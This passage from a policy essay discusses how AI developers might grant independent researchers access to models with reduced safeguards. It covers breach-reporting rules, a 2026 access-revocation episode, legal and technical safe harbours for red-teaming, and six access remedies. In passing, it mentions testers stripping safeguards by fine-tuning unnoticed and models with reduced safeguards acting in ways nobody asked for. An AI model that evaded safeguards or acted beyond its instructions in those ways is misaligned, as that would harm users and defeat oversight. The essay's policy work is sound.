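Some schemes are much more likely than others to discover a breach. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed every listing, and an adviser to its oversight committee concluded that the charity might never have known about the sale without the anonymous warning. A developer that hosts its model sees all 900 requests and may notice that they come from an unfamiliar network. It therefore has less need to frighten people into reporting, except about what happens to the answers afterwards.

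Real cases can't settle the matter, because successfully hidden breaches do not appear in any record. The known cases weakly support the claim. The researcher who first warned UK Biobank asked for anonymity and was presumably in China, where honest researchers had the most to lose from a national scandal. The researcher may also have feared the sellers or their own employer. NIH was often lenient with researchers who reported themselves, and it did receive such reports.

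However, the collective penalty did not stop another anonymous researcher from reporting suspected misuse. On 25 April, two days after UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone, the researcher wrote to report a training company that seemed to be using UK Biobank's data without permission. But the penalty was already in place, so another report could hardly make things worse, and the publicity may have prompted this one.

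The two outside testers also reported their incidents to OpenAI. They could expect the developers to find out eventually, and UK AISI published its own account. Neither suffered any announced loss of access, which probably encourages others to report. But a small evaluator that depends on one developer for its income might expect worse treatment.

Much of the problem comes from using one penalty for two different acts. Leaking a key by accident and hiding the leak need different responses, and a developer can publish both in advance. For the invented breach, the rules might be:

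1. The developer cancels the leaked key at once, whoever was at fault.
2. It suspends the whole organisation only while it can't tell how far the leak spread, and reviews the suspension every few days.
3. An organisation that sends a first warning within 24 hours keeps its access once it has fixed the cause, unless it was reckless or has done the same thing before.
4. An organisation that knew and kept quiet loses its access, along with the managers who made that decision.
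5. Employees can report directly to the developer without going through a manager, and the developer doesn't reveal their names.
6. The developer warns anyone whom the stranger may have attacked.

Britain licenses people, projects and workplaces separately for animal research, so the regulator can revoke one person's licence without closing the laboratory. AI developers could similarly cancel one access key without stopping the rest if they recorded who holds each key and which project it serves.

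The developer could also cap the liability of an organisation that reports in time. With a cap of $500,000, the evaluation organisation would survive the leak and its insurer would know the most it might have to pay. Someone else would have to cover the remaining $1.5 million. If that fell to the small company, a victim that had never heard of the evaluation organisation or its model would be paying to encourage honest reporting. The developer has a stronger reason to pay, because it chose to open the model and earns money from it.

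## Giving independent researchers a way in

Few independent researchers could pay for the damage a stolen access key might cause, and they have no employer to share the cost. A developer can avoid the problem by turning away everyone without an institution, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for the upper tiers of their cybersecurity programmes. But this excludes some people who do useful work, and there are several ways to let them in at lower risk.

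### Who independent researchers are

Some independent researchers run a one-person business, study AI in the evenings after an unrelated job, or are between posts. Others have an employer that can't or won't sponsor them.

In 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning that it produced close copies of existing works. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote with 22 others, Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so he soon lost hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts.

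In security, Max Justicz found the severe flaw in Debian's software as a hobbyist while working at a robotics company. AppSec Santa, a one-person research practice, wrote about a computer worm that spread through a hijacked package from the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched infected computers for active logins to AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

These single cases don't show how much independents contribute overall. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outside testers found in released models. For example, safeguards worked less well in languages with little training data, and testers could remove them by fine-tuning without the developer noticing. But university researchers, including several of the paper's own authors, did much of that work. The best argument for admitting independents is that they choose their own questions. Midjourney, for example,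 had little reason to pay anyone to find out how closely its images copied other people's.

### How each unit shuts them out

When trust attaches to institutions, an independent researcher has nobody to sign the application. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the middle tier requires registration, proof of identity and agreement to usage terms, which someone working alone could manage. The top tier, which covers models at or near the frontier, is limited to "vetted organizations and purposes". An independent researcher could therefore study every model except those that raise the most serious questions.

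Some programmes with much lower stakes also filter by institution. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared the public terms of ten programmes that offer academic and nonprofit researchers AI models, credits or computing time. Five of them accepted only certain types of institution.

Project approval can exclude independents in the same way if the application asks for an affiliation, as the EU's does for platforms' internal data.

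Vetting individuals excludes the fewest people, but someone working alone has to meet every requirement without help. OpenAI rejects two specific models of security key, so a researcher may buy one that it won't accept. Someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good, and support staff can't restore it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts there under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements, so references or publications wouldn't help applicants in those regions.

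People with an employer can end up in a similar position. Lavinda, a researcher in a university chemistry department, describes receiving a workspace for 25 people from an AI company. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data and received an automatic ticket number, but no other reply within 18 days or by the time the paper came out. This is one person's account of one university, and the access was ordinary, with no reduction in the model's refusals. But if a university can't decide whether its own staff may use a free product, it is unlikely to vouch for an outside researcher who wants a more dangerous one.

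### The loss of Daybreak Blue in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI launched the Daybreak tiers, individuals with Daybreak Blue began reporting that they had lost access. OpenAI has published a short explanation, and most of the other details come from users.

OpenAI said in a reply to the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* on its community forum that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again, and that it had emailed them instructions. On its help page, OpenAI wrote that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised. It said it would review new applications under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee approval.

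Users said they often could not regain access. One verified on 11 August and used Daybreak Blue normally until it disappeared. Another followed OpenAI's instructions three times, was rejected each time, and then couldn't start the process at all. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month reported reapplying on support staff's advice and being told that the account was ineligible or that their identity could not be verified. Support staff then said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

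Nobody outside OpenAI can check these complaints. Some posts appear in both threads, so a simple count would overstate the number of complaints. People who got their access back also had less reason to write. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it removed, how many passed the second time, or what the fault was.

OpenAI's wording is consistent with two explanations. The fault may have deleted the records of people who had properly qualified, in which case the later refusals were probably mistakes. Or it may have approved people who should have failed, in which case OpenAI was right to remove them, though it had already let them work for weeks. A user who gets the message "ineligible" can't tell which happened.

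The episode would have been less damaging if OpenAI had left existing members' access on for two weeks while they verified again. This would have carried some risk if the fault had let in the wrong people, but the risk would have been small because Daybreak Blue gives members little extra access.

Organisations also got better help with access problems. OpenAI referred them to their account team, while it sent individuals to support staff who couldn't change a verification result.

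### One approval in an afternoon

AppSec Santa's author had a much better experience with Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for Claude Code to explain how the worm stole logins, and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. The author applied at noon and was approved at 3:27 pm the same day, although Anthropic had allowed itself two business days. A similar question then got a full technical answer.

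The form was for organisations, so the author applied as a "public single-author research practice". The application cited the author's article on the worm and three security companies' analyses of the worm. Anthropic could read the article and see what the access was for. In effect, it judged a person's published work and a specific project, but approved a one-member organisation.

This is one applicant's account, published in the practice's own newsletter, so it doesn't show that Anthropic treats independents better than OpenAI does. Anthropic has also since reorganised the programme into tiers, and the same application today might get Defense Access at most. The author suspects that Anthropic looks for published work tied to a named organisation, which would not help a talented beginner with no publications.

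### The 2024 case for safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues started instead with independent researchers, who in 2024 mostly used the same products as everyone else and feared that companies would punish them for testing those products. Most large developers' terms prohibited attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

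They argued that this discouraged more research than it stopped. A researcher who depends on an account for other work won't risk losing it, or may test something harmless instead of something important. Companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute because the companies chose who got in. The authors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and said people without connections might never get a reply. They based this on informal conversations with colleagues, and acknowledged that the sample left out people whom the rules had put off entirely.

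They proposed two voluntary promises:

- Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had penalised wrongly.

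The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because otherwise it could withdraw the promise from anyone who embarrassed it.

A safe harbour protects anyone who behaves properly, with no advance check on the person, institution or project, so an artist has the same standing as a professor. Someone who sold a method of attack would lose the protection and could be sued or prosecuted.

But a safe harbour only protects access that a researcher already has. Longpre and colleagues called it a precondition for earlier or deeper access. A promise not to suspend accounts has also become less useful since 2024, because developers now block many more requests as they arrive. Axios reported that by August 2026 many security defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. A safe harbour would let them keep sending requests but wouldn't stop the models from refusing them.

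### What developers have done since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous, and the word "academic" gives researchers without a university affiliation reason to worry that they aren't covered.

Developers have since become clearer about who can apply for access. Lavinda examined ten programmes in September 2026, six of them run by AI companies, and found that nine stated at least one condition of eligibility. But six of the ten didn't say how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about how recipients used it. Between five and seven didn't say who is responsible for the people a recipient adds. The range comes from two separate AI-assisted readings of the same documents, which often disagreed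 on interpretation.

Appeals have improved less. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence that OpenAI let users appeal when it enforced its usage policy against them. Two years later, applicants for Daybreak Blue had no way to appeal.

### The case for keeping independents out

Impostors can also use any route that admits honest researchers without an employer. It will attract them because it is the only route that doesn't require them to invent a job or deceive a university.

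Suppose 400 affiliated researchers apply, including 4 who intend misuse, and 66 independent researchers apply, including 6 who intend misuse. Suppose also that the developer checks only identity and record, and that this stops 70% of the applicants who intend misuse but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Affiliated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants approved | 376.2 | 57 |
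| Bad applicants approved | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of approved people who are bad | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Independent researchers make up about 14% of applicants but 60% of the bad actors who get access. A developer could reasonably decide that giving access to 57 honest researchers does not justify the risk.

Testing models at home is dangerous even when the researcher is honest. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model itself may do something nobody asked for. Few people have the equipment and patience to build a properly isolated test environment at home, and the developer can't visit to check. Even professional testers get it wrong, as Irregular did when a configuration mistake let models reach a real website. By 5 August, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had created a tag to track accidental cyberattacks.

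Both objections matter much more for a helpful-only model than for something like Daybreak Blue. But excluding independent researchers would still leave room for misuse through approved institutions. The people who sold UK Biobank's data got it through accounts at approved hospitals.

### Six possible remedies

Each remedy supplies something that an independent lacks, and someone has to bear the risk of supplying it.

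| Remedy | Who bears most of the risk | Nearest existing model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host institution sponsors outsiders | The host | The University of Michigan's role in research on Meta's user data | Staff time and liability |
| A fellowship | The employer, while the post lasts | Ordinary temporary employment | A salary |
| An established researcher vouches | The developer, and the voucher's reputation | Proposed supervised accreditation for UK government data | An advantage for people with contacts |
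| Supervised use in a third party's secure setting | The operator | Accredited processors of UK government data | Building and staffing it |
| Project approval without affiliation | The developer | EU access to platforms' public data | Reviewers' time |
| An outside body hears appeals | The developer, if the body can overrule it | Proposed right of appeal for UK government data | Reviewers who can see confidential reasons |

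**Host institutions.** Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities and nonprofits authorise researchers. A host would receive its own API keys, decide who may use them, and answer for any misuse traced to them. They proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that already passes on credits from AI companies to researchers. The pilot would help choose the hosts, because a company choosing alone might pick only a few or leave out its critics.

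In another invented example, a host sponsors 20 outside researchers for six months. For each one, it spends 2 hours checking the person, 10 hours checking the project and an hour a week on supervision for 26 weeks. That comes to 760 hours, or $45,600 at $60 an hour, which is about $2,280 per researcher. A foundation could afford that, but the liability might be much larger. Under OpenAI's August terms for organisations, which set no cap, the host would owe OpenAI for any losses caused by one careless researcher. It couldn't dismiss that researcher or take back their laptop, as it could with an employee. A developer that wants hosts should cap what they owe and give each researcher a separate key, so that one breach doesn't shut out the other 19.

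**Fellowships.** An organisation can remove most of these difficulties by employing the researcher for six months and supplying a laptop, a manager and a desk. The developer then deals with an ordinary member of staff. A fellowship costs far more per person than hosting, so few people would benefit. Someone like Justicz, who does this work as a hobby in the evenings, would have to leave a good job to take one. If the developer pays the salary, the researcher is no longer independent in the sense that mattered to Southen.

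**Vouching.** A reference from an established researcher takes little effort and gives the developer information about the applicant that a passport can't. But requiring one would formalise the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues complained about, since the applicants with the fewest contacts would be the least able to find a voucher. It could also lead applicants to flatter or pay potential vouchers. A developer could limit each voucher to two people a year and suspend any who knowingly backed an impostor. For someone without contacts, published work can serve the same purpose as a reference, as it apparently did for AppSec Santa.

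Of these remedies, a secure setting deals most directly with the problem of the home office, because the researcher works on a locked-down system run by a third party, like those that host government data. Charnock and colleagues want tools of this kind to make outside evaluation cheaper and more secure. If a setting costs $300,000 a year to run, the cost per researcher is $5,000 with 60 researchers and $30,000 with ten, so several developers would do well to share one. The operator can make mistakes too, and would need the same checks as any other institution.

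A developer can approve a project without requiring the researcher to have an affiliation. It judges the plan and sets narrow limits, and no employer signs. This suits work with a clear boundary, such as AppSec Santa's questions about one worm. Someone could still get access by copying a good plan, so the developer carries nearly all the risk. Reviewers could start with studies that need few requests and whose results the applicant agrees to publish.

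**Outside appeals.** Developers have a reason not to explain refusals, since impostors could use an explanation to improve their next application. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy could read the reasons without passing them on. Longpre and colleagues wanted such a process to have published criteria and a deadline. In August, a reviewer could have examined the failed applications together, as one user asked OpenAI to do, and found out whether they had a common cause. If 300 people appealed in a year and each case took 3 hours, the work would take 900 hours, a little over half a full-time job. The reviewer might be able to grant access, or only to order a new check by different staff. A developer would accept the second far more readily, and it would probably have been enough for people locked out by a technical fault.

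### A route for the independent researcher

The independent researcher in the earlier example wants a model with reduced refusals so they can study how its safeguards fail. No single remedy is enough for this case, but a developer could combine some of them.

1. The developer checks the researcher's identity and reads their public work. Someone with no public work first does a small study using the ordinary product, under a safe harbour.
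2. A reviewer approves one study, with a limited subject, a cap on requests and an end date. The form doesn't ask for an employer.
3. The researcher works in a third party's secure setting, and the operator checks the draft paper for working attacks before it leaves.
4. The developer covers harm above a fixed sum, since neither the operator nor the researcher could.
5. An outside reviewer can order a second check of any refusal or removal.
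6. The developer publishes how many people without an institution applied, how many got in, and how long it took. Lavinda recommends recording the time from award to first use, and the same figure would reveal whether this route works in practice.

The extra supervision would not be worth it for the Daybreak Blue tier, where the first and fifth steps would probably be enough. The full route makes sense for a model that complies with most harmful requests.

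A researcher in a region where the developer's identity check doesn't work would still fail at the first step. A local university might be able to examine documents that the developer's contractor can't, and host the researcher. That would help only where the developer trusts the university and does not fear that the local government could force the university to hand over access.
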